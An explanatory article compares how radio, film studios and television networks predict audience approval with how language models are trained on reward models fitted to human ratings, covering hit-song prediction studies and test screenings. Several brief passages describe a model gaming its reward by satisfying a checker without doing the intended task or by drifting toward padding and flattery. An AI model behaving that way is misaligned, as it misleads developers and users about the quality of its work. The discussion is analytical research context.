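# What optimizing songs, films and television for predicted approval suggests about training language models on human raters

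## How audience predictors and reward models work

Audience prediction means estimating how people will respond to a song, film or programme, and using the estimate to decide what to release, change or drop. American radio had a machine for this by the late 1930s, and record companies, film studios and television networks all use some form of it today. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, took up a similar method around 2019. They ask people to judge a model's answers, build a second program that predicts those judgments, and adjust the model so that its answers score higher. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Preference training is a broader term for any method that changes a language model so that its outputs score higher with people or with a program that predicts their judgments.

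Audience prediction and reward modeling share their main parts. A maker, such as a studio or an AI company, has more candidate works than it can release, or one work that it could finish in several ways. A predictor, which may be a person, a survey or a program, estimates how an audience will respond to each candidate. The maker then keeps the candidate with the best prediction, or revises the work until the prediction improves. The target is what the maker or society wants from the work, such as lasting enjoyment, revenue, or a true and useful answer. Nobody can measure the target directly when the maker has to decide, so the maker relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a test score. Optimization pressure is how strongly the maker optimizes for the proxy. A radio station that picks from forty songs applies far less of it than a training run that scores a model's answers to tens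 of thousands of prompts and alters the model after each batch.

### Instruments for predicting an audience

Music stations usually predict what listeners will like through callout research. *Ratings Analysis*, by Webster, Phalen and Lichty, describes this as a telephone survey in which interviewers play a sample of listeners the hook, or most memorable phrase, of several songs. The station then adjusts its playlist to the results. According to Coleman Insights' *Why Does My Radio Station Need Callout Research?* (2024), a blog post from a firm that sells the surveys, they now run online every week or two and cover about 30 to 40 songs. Respondents report whether they know each song and, if so, how much they like or dislike it. Another research vendor's answer scale, in All Access' *What Research Respondents Can Tell You About Songs*, runs from "favorites" down to "never liked it", with a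 separate answer for songs the listener has grown tired of. Most of the options name an action, such as turning the song up or changing the station. In a 2006 result reported by Christianity Today, Chris Tomlin's "How Great Is Our God" scored 4.45 out of 5 among women aged 35 to 44, and 99 percent of them knew it, but 24 percent gave it a high mark for "burn", the trade's word for fatigue. Dislike matters as much as love because an irritated listener leaves. Coleman Insights compares two songs with equally passionate fans, one disliked by 5 percent of listeners and the other by 25 percent, and treats the second as the riskier choice.

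Record companies have also bought predictions from software. The best-known product of the 2000s was Hit Song Science, from the Spanish company Polyphonic HMI. A client emailed a recording, the program compared its melody, harmony, chords, beat, tempo and pitch with those of past hits, and a report came back within a day, according to Stereophile's *Music by the Numbers*. A Guardian article that KDnuggets (2005) reposted says the report showed a cloud of dots, a red dot for the client's song, and a score. The clients in the article got a seven and expected it to get them a meeting with a record company. Stereophile repeated a figure of 95 percent accuracy. Pachet (2011), in *Hit Song Science*, objected that the companies selling such predictions disclosed neither their methods nor any data that outsiders could use to check them. Of all the media instruments, Polyphonic's program is built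 most like the ones AI companies use, since it is fitted to old verdicts and scores a new work without any listener hearing it.

Film studios use preview cards to test unfinished films. After a screening, each member of a recruited audience fills in a short questionnaire that asks for an overall grade, typically from excellent to poor, and whether they would recommend the film to friends. The studio may recut the film based on the totals. These cards rate the film only as a whole, but broadcasters have long collected more detailed reactions. In the late 1930s CBS developed the program analyzer. Webster and colleagues describe how people sat in an auditorium, listened to a new radio programme and voted at regular intervals on what they liked and disliked. Television networks test pilots in the same way before broadcast, and often retest running series to see which characters and story lines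 still appeal.

Once a programme is on the air, the measure of its audience is its rating, the percentage of all homes with television that are tuned to it. Its share is the percentage of homes with a set in use that are tuned to it. If a town has 1,000 homes with television, and at nine in the evening 600 of them have a set on and 150 are watching a drama, the drama has a rating of 15 (150 out of 1,000) and a share of 25 (150 out of 600). If at midnight only 200 homes have a set on and 50 of them are watching a film, the film's share is also 25, but its rating is 5. Webster and colleagues note that shares are therefore of limited use in selling advertising, where the buyer pays for the size of the audience. A rating also depends on whether homes or people are counted. If one person in each of 100 four-person homes is watching a station, the station has a household rating of 100 and a person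 rating of 25.

A rating is an estimate of past viewing, based on a sample. It becomes a prediction when a network renews a series, or an advertiser buys time in it, assuming that next month's audience will resemble last month's. Hugh Beville, a former network executive whom Webster and colleagues quote, said that ratings determine the price of programmes, the pay of performers and the jobs of managers, among other things.

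### From two answers to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 as the standard early one. It starts with a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", such a model may just add more questions about capitals. So before preference training, the developer trains it on example questions with good answers, about ten thousand in the early recipes, until it answers reliably.

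A rater is a person who scores or compares model outputs to produce training data. In a comparison, the rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The scale often has five points, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better"; some early projects used eight points, with no option for a tie. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, so a slight preference can count as much as a strong one. They ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other, so both may be wrong.

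Most of these comparisons come from paid workforces under contract. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Chatbot makers also collect judgments from users, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by showing two answers side by side, though it varies whether they train on these or only use them to compare models. Comparisons help most when the answers come from a model closely related to the one being trained, so developers collect more as the model changes. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

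With the comparisons in hand, the developer fits a reward model, a model that gives any output a score predicting the raters' preference. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, r. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability pA / (pA + pB). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), gives the form that developers use:

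P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A 73 percent of the time. Fitting penalises bad predictions. If the rater chose A, the penalty is −log(0.73), or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −log(0.27), or 1.31, and fitting raises B's score relative to A's. The procedure adjusts the model's settings to make the average penalty over many thousands of pairs as small as possible.

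The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 give the same 73 percent, so a reward of 1.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the reward for another answer to the same prompt. The formula also doesn't show why raters disagree. It can give 73 percent whether every rater picks A about three times in four, or 73 percent of raters always pick A and the rest never do. A radio programmer would see the difference in a callout report, which lists liking, dislike and fatigue separately. Lambert describes the reward model as compressing preferences that have many dimensions into a single scale.

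The standard reward model gives one score to a whole answer, so it also resembles the preview card more than the program analyzer. For reasoning tasks, developers have built a counterpart to the analyzer called the process reward model, which marks each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the words in high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm does not pursue reward alone. It raises

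average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. To compute it, one takes an answer from the trained model, divides the probability that the trained model gives it by the probability that the starting model gave it, takes the logarithm, and averages over many answers. If training has raised the probability of some answer from one in a thousand to one in ten, the ratio is 100 and its logarithm about 4.6. With β at 0.1, that answer pays a penalty of 0.46, and a reward of 1.2 shrinks to 0.74. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point; a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward. The penalty has a practical purpose. Raters judged answers much like those the starting model writes, and the further the trained model strays from them, the more the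 reward model is guessing.

Best-of-n is simpler. The language model produces n candidate answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change, and raising n increases the optimization pressure. Radio testing, as Pachet describes it, works in nearly the same way. A panel ranks a batch of songs, and the station plays only those at the top. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

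### Goodhart's law

Economists have long worried that a proxy becomes less reliable when it is used for control. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began to use the money supply as a guide. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that year that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he recalls that he meant the line as a humorous aside and had only limited evidence for it. The version most people now quote is Marilyn Strathern's later restatement: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be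 a good measure".

Steele (1999) gives an everyday example in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* Sales of wedding rings may well genuinely predict births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings. Steele also suspects that Goodhart overstated the point for effect, and Goodhart's wording leaves open how soon and how completely a relationship breaks down.

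For songs and chatbots, the law concerns the relationship between a predictor's scores and the target, which held, more or less, among the works that existed when somebody built the predictor. That relationship can weaken because people react, as when songwriters start to write for the predictor, but it can also weaken through selection alone. Suppose the real quality of a model's possible answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve of the same width but are unrelated to quality. The best-scoring of sixteen answers will then score about 2.5 above the average, but only half of that will be quality, and the rest will be error.

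In this mild case the chosen answer is still better than an average one, but the score overstates its quality. Quality falls only if the errors favour something that makes answers worse, such as padding or flattery. Overoptimization means raising the proxy past the point where the target stops improving or starts to fall, and researchers have measured how it progresses with reward models.

### Other training signals in 2025 and 2026

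Raters are no longer the only source of reward, and for some skills they are not the main one. Where a computer can check an answer, developers reward correctness directly. A program compares the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The Allen Institute for AI added a small final stage of this training to its 2024 model Tülu 3, using roughly ten thousand checkable prompts after about a million preference pairs. DeepSeek relied more heavily on checkable problems, training its reasoning model R1 on them at length and using preference reward models only in a final mixed stage. For models that act as agents, using software tools over many steps, the reward may come at the end of the whole task. Lambert describes several recent recipes, including those for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, in which the developer trains around ten specialist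 models and then distils their skills into a single one.

Developers also use language models as raters. An AI judge picks the better of two answers or grades a single one. Anthropic's constitutional AI, an early and influential example, has a model judge answers against written principles. Rubrics came into wide use later, around 2025. A model writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and a judge grades the answer against that list. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

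Checking an answer with a program tests whether it is correct instead of predicting whether people will approve of it, although a model can learn to satisfy the checker without doing what its developer wanted. A judge or a rubric still predicts approval, but is one step further removed from the people it stands in for. The comparison with songs, films and television therefore applies most directly to the parts of an answer that no program can grade, such as tone, length, layout, advice and fiction. Much of preference training is aimed at these parts. Lambert describes it as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

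People in radio, film and television have used predictions of audience approval to shape their work for decades, and language models have been trained on predicted approval for several years. We can ask of both whether the output became more alike, whether it came to favor surface cues, and whether its quality fell. Surface cues are easily noticed features, such as loudness in a recording or length in an answer, that raise approval without a matching gain in what approval is supposed to measure.

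## How well hit songs can be predicted

Companies that sold hit scores assumed that a recording contains enough information to predict whether it will become a hit. In 2005, Dhanaraj and Logan published what was probably the first scientific test of this assumption. According to Pachet, they trained a program on about 1,700 songs, using measurements of each song's sound and of how closely its lyrics matched eight groups of related words. The program told hits from other songs better than chance with either kind of measurement, but using both worked no better than using one. The result lent some support to Polyphonic HMI and to rival consultancies such as Platinum Blue.

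Pachet and Roy (2008), in *Hit Song Science is Not yet a Science*, tested the idea on 32,978 songs and got much less encouraging results. Their data came from HiFind, whose staff had listened to every song in full and marked which of 632 labels applied. Most labels described qualities such as tempo, instruments and mood, but three recorded low, medium or high popularity, based on the charts and music history. Pachet and Roy trained one program on general-purpose measurements of the sound and another on features Sony had developed for popular music, such as the proportion of perfect cadences. They trained a third on all the human labels except the three for popularity.

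Simple accuracy would have been a misleading measure here. If 30 songs in 1,000 are hits, a program that never predicts a hit is right 97 percent of the time. Pachet and Roy used the F-measure instead:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of predicted hits that really are hits, and recall, R, is the share of real hits that the program finds. A program that flags 100 of the 1,000 songs and catches 10 of the 30 hits has a precision of 0.10, a recall of 0.33 and an F of about 0.15. Pachet and Roy calculated F for the songs that carried a label and again for those that didn't, and kept the lower figure. As a baseline they used random guesses made in the right proportions. The scores, in percent, were:

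| Popularity label | General sound features | Sony's features | Human labels | Letters in the title | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 35 | 41 | 32 | 27 |
| Medium | 36 | 34 | 37 | 28 | 22 |
| High | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For high popularity, no program beat random guessing by more than a point. The program in the fifth column used only how often each letter of the alphabet occurred in the song's title, and it did as well on hits as the programs that analysed the music. The rarity of hits alone can't explain the failure, because few songs carried the label "nostalgic mood" either, and Sony's features scored 48 on that label, compared with 6 for random guessing.

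Pachet and Roy concluded that the programs had learned almost nothing about popularity. That slightly overstates the failure in the first two rows, where the programs beat guessing by 14 and 15 points with the human labels and by only 5 or 6 with the title letters. The features seem to carry some information about which songs stay obscure but none about which become hits. Pachet and Roy did not rule out that better features would improve the predictions.

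### Why the same songs ended with different ranks

Better features would improve predictions only to the extent that a song's sound determines its success. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) examined this in the Music Lab experiment, which ran the same small music market repeatedly. The experiment recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 unknown songs by unknown bands. Participants could play a song, rate it and then download it. Those in the independent condition saw only the names of the bands and songs, while those in the social-influence condition also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

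They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, the social-influence worlds listed them with the most downloaded at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009) report that in the first experiment a participant had about a 20 percent chance of playing the most popular song and a 7 percent chance of playing one of average popularity. With the ranked list, the chances were almost 50 percent and about 5 percent.

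These listening habits explain how the same songs came to rank differently in different worlds. The first few dozen people in a world happen to download one good song slightly more than another. Later arrivals see the higher count and are more likely to play that song. Because people have to play a song before they can download it, its lead tends to grow. In another world, the first arrivals favour a different song, and that song's lead grows. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage.

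Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent condition. The best songs by this measure never did very badly in the social-influence worlds, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Success was also more unequal in those worlds. In the second experiment, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (maximum inequality), was 0.19 in the independent condition and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight social-influence worlds. The average gap between a song's market shares in two worlds was about 50 percent larger with the ranked list than with the grid, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

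### The ceiling on a predictor that has only the song

Music Lab implies that the accuracy of a program working from the recording alone has a limit that more training data cannot raise. In a simple model, a song's success in any one world is the sum of a part that the song determines, which is the same in every world, and a part due to luck, which differs from world to world. Let s be the share of the variation in success that comes from the songs. Success in one world then has a correlation of s with success in another, and a program that predicted the song's part perfectly would have a correlation of √s with success in either. The best possible correlation is therefore about 0.71 if s is 0.5, and about 0.45 if s is 0.2.

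Nobody knows s for the real music business, because the business has only one history. Salganik and Watts call the ratio of signal to noise in real markets an open question. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing, critics and the media also matter, which would lower the ceiling on prediction. Their data do show a signal, since a song's average success over the eight worlds was closely related to its appeal in the independent condition. But a predictor of appeal could be right about the average and still wrong about the one history that takes place. Outcomes also varied most for the most appealing songs, which makes failure easier to predict than success. Pachet and Roy's programs showed a similar pattern of errors.

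A song's appeal depends partly on who is listening. In a third experiment, Salganik and Watts invited an older, more international group of 2,930 people to hear the same songs, and the songs' appeal to this group correlated at only 0.37 with their appeal to the earlier one. Some of the mismatch must be sampling error, since the average song got fewer than 50 downloads in each independent condition. But a program trained on one audience would have predicted the other's taste poorly even without social influence.

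The same two researchers also tested whether false information about popularity could become true. *Leading the Herd astray* (2008) reports an experiment in which 12,207 participants used a similar market, but with the popularity ranking inverted so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered in the long run, however, so the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. Showing false popularity also made popularity track appeal less closely and led participants to download fewer songs overall. A later paper, *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, emphasizes the recovery and argues that enough people resist the crowd for better options to come back.

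### How a study of 24 songs reached 97 percent

*Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak, 2023) reported accuracy far above anything in this earlier work. The researchers played 24 recent songs to 33 people who wore heart-rate sensors. A streaming service had picked 13 hits, each with over 700,000 streams, and 11 flops. The method resembles the CBS program analyzer more than Hit Song Science because it uses listeners' reactions instead of the recording. Commercial software turned the heart data into a measure called immersion, which is supposed to reflect attention and emotion. The researchers then calculated each song's average immersion and a measure of its least immersive stretches.

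A standard statistical model using these two numbers correctly classified 69 percent of the hits and 62 percent of the flops. Merritt and colleagues also wanted to try machine learning, but 24 cases are far too few to train on, so they used a program to generate 10,000 synthetic cases with the same statistical properties as the real ones. They trained their model on half of the synthetic cases and tested it on the other half, which it classified with 97 percent accuracy.

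The researchers expanded 24 songs into 10,000 cases, over 400 for each song, before dividing them into training and test halves, and that order produced the result. A test is informative only if the model has not already seen the test cases or near-copies of them. When it has, statisticians call the problem data leakage. The type of model made the leakage worse. Almost all the weight in the final prediction went to a nearest-neighbours method, which finds the three training cases most like the new one and copies their label. For a synthetic test case, those three are likely to have been generated from the same real song.

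Researchers at Princeton reran the analysis with the error corrected, and accuracy was little better than random. When they left the synthetic data as they were, they could raise accuracy to 100 percent. Their earlier work had found leakage in hundreds of papers across more than a dozen fields. Merritt and colleagues had also tested their model on the 24 original songs and got 23 right, but all the training data came from those songs. They acknowledged that they had no outside songs to test and that the model might have overfitted, meaning it learned quirks of its training data that don't recur elsewhere. Scientific American reported the 97 percent along with reservations from other researchers in the field.

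Participants in the study also rated how much they liked each song from 1 to 10. Among those who already knew the songs, liking correlated with the number of streams at 0.54. Those who didn't know the songs gave hits an average of 4.49 and flops 4.48. With only 24 songs, the evidence is weak, but if the pattern holds, part of a high score in a radio station's callout survey reflects how often listeners have already heard the song.

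### Accuracy in chart studies

Studies of the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, often report accuracies near 90 percent, but much of this success comes from the choice of data. *Beyond the Hook* (Mountzouris, 2025) took the 3,590 singles that had entered the chart from a list of 30,000 popular singles and added an equal number that had not. Three different programs then sorted the two groups with about 90 percent accuracy. By far the most useful input was Spotify's popularity score, which summarises how much and how recently people have streamed a song. Record companies don't have that score before a song is released. Billboard also counts streams when it compiles the chart, so for recent songs the score partly measures what the program is supposed to predict.

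The equal numbers of hits and non-hits also matter, because only 12 percent of the songs in the original list had charted. One of Mountzouris's programs correctly identified 98.6 percent of the charting songs and 81.3 percent of the others. If it performed equally well on all 30,000 songs in the original list, it would correctly flag about 3,540 hits and wrongly flag about 4,940 other songs, so about 58 percent of its predicted hits would be wrong. That percentage would be higher for a random batch of new releases, which would contain a smaller share of hits.

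High accuracy can also make a program look better than it is when non-hits far outnumber hits. Mountzouris reviews a study by Kawawa-Beaudan and Garza of 7,556 songs, 254 of which were hits. The best program was 96.8 percent accurate but found only about 22 percent of the hits. Calling every song a non-hit would have been 96.6 percent accurate.

Accuracy also depends on how much the non-hits resemble the hits. If a researcher compares chart singles with amateur recordings, a program can do well by detecting expensive studio production, but that doesn't help a label choose among its own professionally produced singles. The AUC is one way to compare results across different mixtures of hits and non-hits. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hit, where 0.5 is chance. Kim and Oh, also in Mountzouris's review, predicted only whether a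 song would reach the top ten, and their best program had an AUC of 0.711.

### Recent predictions from sound alone

AI-generated songs give researchers a better test of whether popularity can be heard in a recording, because most have no famous artist or record label behind them. Services such as Suno and Udio produce these songs from a user's written request. In *APEX*, Husain and Herremans (2026) trained a program on about 211,000 of them, some 10,000 hours of audio, to predict a streams score and a likes score, each calculated from a song's rank within the collection. On roughly 25,000 songs it had not trained on, its predictions correlated at about 0.35 with streams and 0.41 with likes.

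These correlations are modest, with the predictions accounting for about 12 percent of the variation in the streams score and 17 percent of that in likes. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, the program would pick the more streamed of two random songs about 61 times in 100, and the more liked about 63 times. That is better than Pachet and Roy found, but the two tests aren't directly comparable, because spotting a rare hit is harder than ranking ordinary songs. The remaining error may come from features the program misses or from the kind of luck seen in Music Lab, since these services also show listeners what others have played and liked.

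Husain and Herremans then tested APEX on 1,259 comparisons from Music Arena, a website where people hear two songs generated from the same prompt and choose one. The songs came from eleven generators that were not in APEX's training data. The predicted streams score alone predicted listeners' choices with an AUC of 0.557, and the predicted likes score with an AUC of only 0.518, barely above chance. The best result, 0.642, came from a second program that combined these scores with APEX's estimates of qualities such as coherence and memorability, and that was trained on other choices from Music Arena. Predicted popularity on one platform is thus a weak guide to what a person will prefer in a direct comparison elsewhere. Husain and Herremans nevertheless suggest that developers could use such scores to train music generators.

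APEX estimated the aesthetic qualities much better than popularity, with correlations of up to 0.75. But its targets for those qualities were scores from another program, which was trained on experts' ratings. Those scores depend only on the recording and are the same every time, so they are easier to predict than the behaviour of a crowd.

A study of Freesound, a library where users share audio files, looked separately at what people choose and what they think of it afterwards. In *Predicting Audio Popularity*, El Hadi, Elbari and colleagues (2026) sorted nearly 18,000 short pieces of music by number of downloads and by average rating. A program that used each file's descriptive data, such as its category, tags and licence, predicted downloads with an F-measure of 0.74, against 0.66 for the best program that used only the sound. For ratings, sound did better, with 0.64 against 0.51 for descriptive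 data. El Hadi and colleagues suggest that users choose a file by its description and rate it by how it sounds.

The explanation is plausible, but both comparisons have a weakness. The descriptive data include the file's age and users' comments, which don't exist yet for a new upload, and this inflates the advantage in predicting downloads. One of the four rating categories consists of files that nobody has rated, so the program was partly predicting whether anyone would rate a file. Like the 97 percent study, the researchers generated synthetic cases to fill out the rarer categories, but they avoided that study's error by setting the test files aside first and adding synthetic cases only to the training data.

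### Reward models as judges of taste

Predicting raters' preferences is easier than predicting hits in one respect. A rater who compares two chatbot answers doesn't see how many other raters chose each one, so earlier choices can't influence later ones. The task is closer to predicting a song's appeal in Music Lab's independent condition than its success in one of the social worlds. A reward model's accuracy depends on how much raters disagree and how much of their taste can be inferred from the text.

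Reward models do very well on some tests. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a paper from ByteDance's Seed laboratory and the research group M-A-P, cites accuracies of 95 percent on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer is typically unsafe, factually wrong or a failure to follow instructions. To test reward models on pairs in which neither answer has such a fault, the researchers had 20 language models write stories, poems, advertisements and other pieces, removed those with serious errors, and asked trained annotators to score the rest for creativity and style. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. In each pair, at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, its score was at least one point higher on a four-point scale, and the lengths were not too far apart.

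The four standard reward models agreed with the annotators 52.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. These pairs should have been easier to judge than pairs drawn at random, because the researchers kept only those with a clear gap in score. The typical standard reward model therefore predicted taste in writing about as badly as the early programs predicted hit songs, even though there was no social influence to explain the poor result.

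The English results for two of the models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, are identical in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average, which suggests that somebody copied most of a row by mistake. Leaving out both rows raises the average across models only to 54.7 percent. AceMath was built to judge mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poems well. The best standard model, RM-Mistral-7B, reached 62.6 percent in English, which is far too high to be chance over 1,200 pairs.

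The paper also stresses how widely accuracy varied by genre, from 18.2 to 81.8 percent. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where nearly all the percentages are multiples of one eleventh, so the category probably contains only about eleven pairs, too few to conclude much about any model.

Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict did better. The best of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8 percent in English, which the abstract reports as the accuracy of the whole group, and 73.3 percent in Chinese. The three models of this kind averaged about 64.6 percent over both languages. The weakest scored 50.3 percent in Chinese, so writing out reasons doesn't guarantee success. General-purpose language models, including versions of Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, averaged 53.9 percent when simply asked to pick the better text. Those models date from 2025, and their successors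 may be better judges. The 81.8 percent, from a fairly small model, is already good evidence that a program can detect much of what these annotators valued.

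## What test screenings measure and change

Hit-song software returns little more than a score, while a studio that tests an unfinished film also learns what several hundred viewers enjoyed, what confused them and how they felt about the ending. The studio still has time to recut or reshoot. Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from Kevin Goetz, who knows the business well but also sells the service. He runs the testing company Screen Engine/ASI and by his own count has tested more than 7,000 films.

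### A recruited screening, step by step

In *Taste Test* (Maytum, 2022), Goetz describes recruiting for test screenings. The testing company and the studio first agree on the audience in a letter, which might specify 60 percent women and 40 percent men. Recruits must also have seen and enjoyed, say, three films from a list of twelve, which keeps people who watch only action films from judging a period romance. About 1,400 people have to accept for 300 to turn up. The company also works out how many invitations it took to fill each seat, because a film that people won't see for free may be hard to sell. Recruits often don't know which film they will see. *Recalling War Stories From Test Screenings* (Marich, 2022) retells the story of a Minneapolis audience that expected *Great Expectations* and got *Titanic*.

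Recruiters for test screenings leave out people who dislike the type of film being shown, so the score measures approval among likely customers. An extreme example of such selection is a post-release survey of people who bought tickets to *Melania*. The Ankler reports that 89 percent said they would definitely recommend the film, although few people went and 72 percent of those who did were 55 or older.

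When the film ends, viewers fill in the preview card, now often on an electronic device. They grade the film, say whether they would recommend it, and name their favourite parts and the most confusing ones. People in the business use "the score" for more than one number. World of Reel uses the percentage of viewers who ticked "excellent" or "very good", and reported in 2026 that the football film *Mr. Irrelevant* got 92. Maytum uses the percentage who would definitely or probably recommend the film, while other accounts count only "definitely". If 90 of 300 viewers tick "excellent", 120 tick "very good" and 135 would definitely recommend the film, it scores 70 by World of Reel's method and 45 if only "definitely" counts.

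Studios then compare the score with those of earlier films, which Marketing Movies says the trade calls "comps". A raw score would mislead them because some kinds of film test worse than others, and Goetz says films that mix genres often test worse. Scores also vary by chance. If 300 people see one cut and a different 300 see the next, the scores can easily differ by 8 points even when the cuts are equally good. The true margin is probably wider, because people in a cinema hear each other laugh, so their answers are not independent.

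About 20 viewers stay behind for a focus group. In *The Art of Audience Test Screening Focus Groups in the Filmmaking Process*, Goetz, Hayman and colleagues explain that staff approach about 30 people before the film starts, looking for talkative, articulate people who match the target audience. Those they keep move to the first two rows, and the filmmakers and executives sit behind them. The moderator has about half an hour. Goetz thinks the most useful question is to ask people who graded the film "very good" why they didn't choose "excellent". One of his moderators, Terri Cavanaugh, also watches how people vote, since someone who ticked a good grade for the ending may raise a hand only halfway when she asks about it. A group of 20 talkative people can't show how common a complaint is, so studios need the cards for that.

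### From previews to market research

Studios held previews long before they had market researchers. The comedian Harold Lloyd was testing his films on audiences by 1928. Less formally, Harry Cohn, the head of Columbia Pictures, once declared a film exactly 19 minutes too long because he had begun to itch in his seat 19 minutes before it ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audience tests*.

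George Gallup brought polling to the studios around 1940. A University of Notre Dame article on Susan Ohmer's history of this work says that RKO Pictures gave him an exclusive contract to test proposed stories, titles and the popularity of actors. He also worked for Walt Disney and David O. Selznick. When Selznick negotiated terms with cinemas, he used a Gallup estimate that 56.5 million Americans were waiting to see *Gone With the Wind*. Critics were already complaining that surveys stifled innovation.

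Gallup mostly tested ideas for films, while the CBS program analyzer tested finished broadcasts moment by moment. Frank Stanton, who built it with the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, described it in an interview for Columbia University Libraries' *Frank Stanton* (2006). Listeners pressed a green button when they liked what they heard, a red one when they disliked it, and neither when they were indifferent. Pens recorded the presses on a roll of paper moving at a steady speed, so an interviewer could later tell a listener that he had stopped liking the programme at one minute and thirteen seconds, and ask him why. The listener might answer that he didn't like the announcer. Stanton considered the interviewing the important part, because many people couldn't say what they disliked until someone pointed them to the moment.

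An interview can also show that a reaction had nothing to do with the programme. Media and Mayhem's *Bear With Me* describes its author's school trip to CBS in the late 1950s. He had hoped to join the audience of a popular show, but a man led him and two classmates away to test an episode of *Dennis the Menace*. He was so angry that he held down the "don't like" button for all 25 minutes.

Joseph Farrell turned film testing into a standard service. In 1978, after working for the Harris Poll, he founded the National Research Group, which applied political polling methods to films, trailers and posters, as Rebecca Keegan of the Los Angeles Times told the radio programme On the Media. By 2003 the studios were spending about $100 million a year on testing films and advertising. Farrell's company had most of that business, although some critics accused it of manipulating its data.

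### Famous cases

The best-known change after a screening is the ending of *Fatal Attraction* (1987). In the first version Alex, the mistress played by Glenn Close, kills herself. Test audiences wanted to see her punished, so Paramount reshot the last eight minutes so that the wife shoots her. Close and the director, Adrian Lyne, had opposed the change. Goetz told Maytum that the score rose by 25 points, far more than chance would explain if the audiences were the usual size. He also thinks the film would have earned $50 million to $75 million with the old ending instead of hundreds of millions. His estimate is a guess, because the film opened in the United States only with the new ending.

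According to HowStuffWorks' *How Audience Testing Works*, a 1939 preview audience for *The Wizard of Oz* felt that "Over the Rainbow" slowed the film down, but its makers kept the song and it won an Academy Award. *Paranormal Activity*, a very cheap horror film from 2007, was going straight to video until an audience in Glendale, California, liked it so much that it got a cinema release. The pilot of *Friends* scored 41 out of 100 and was rated "weak" in an NBC report quoted in Den of Geek's *51 Movies And How They Were Affected by Test Screenings*. Viewers found the characters smug and the coffee house confusing. NBC broadcast the series anyway, and it became one of the most popular comedies in television history.

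Changing a film in response to a bad score doesn't reliably save it. Warner Bros. replaced the open ending of *The Invasion* with a more action-driven one, and the film still failed. The makers of *The Break-Up* shot a second ending because test audiences disliked the first. Test audiences disliked the second just as much, but the film was a hit.

These stories show that a screening can change a film and that scores are sometimes badly wrong. They don't show how often either happens, because people retell the surprising cases, not the films that tested badly, opened unchanged and lost money, or the ones that tested well and did well. We also can't know how *Friends* would have done with more likeable characters, or *The Wizard of Oz* without "Over the Rainbow".

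### Whether scores predict success

No public study seems to compare the screening scores of many films with their later earnings or reputation. The studios and testing companies have the data but treat individual results as secret. Catherine Paura, Farrell's partner, told the Los Angeles Times that market research was never meant to forecast the future. Kevin Goetz 360's *Tales from Hollywoodland* acknowledges that *Get Out* did not test spectacularly and became a success. In *Should I Keep Posting Early Test Screening Reactions?*, Ruimy (2025) considered giving up his reports on previews because test audiences had given mixed responses to *Hamnet* and *Sinners*, which wider audiences then praised.

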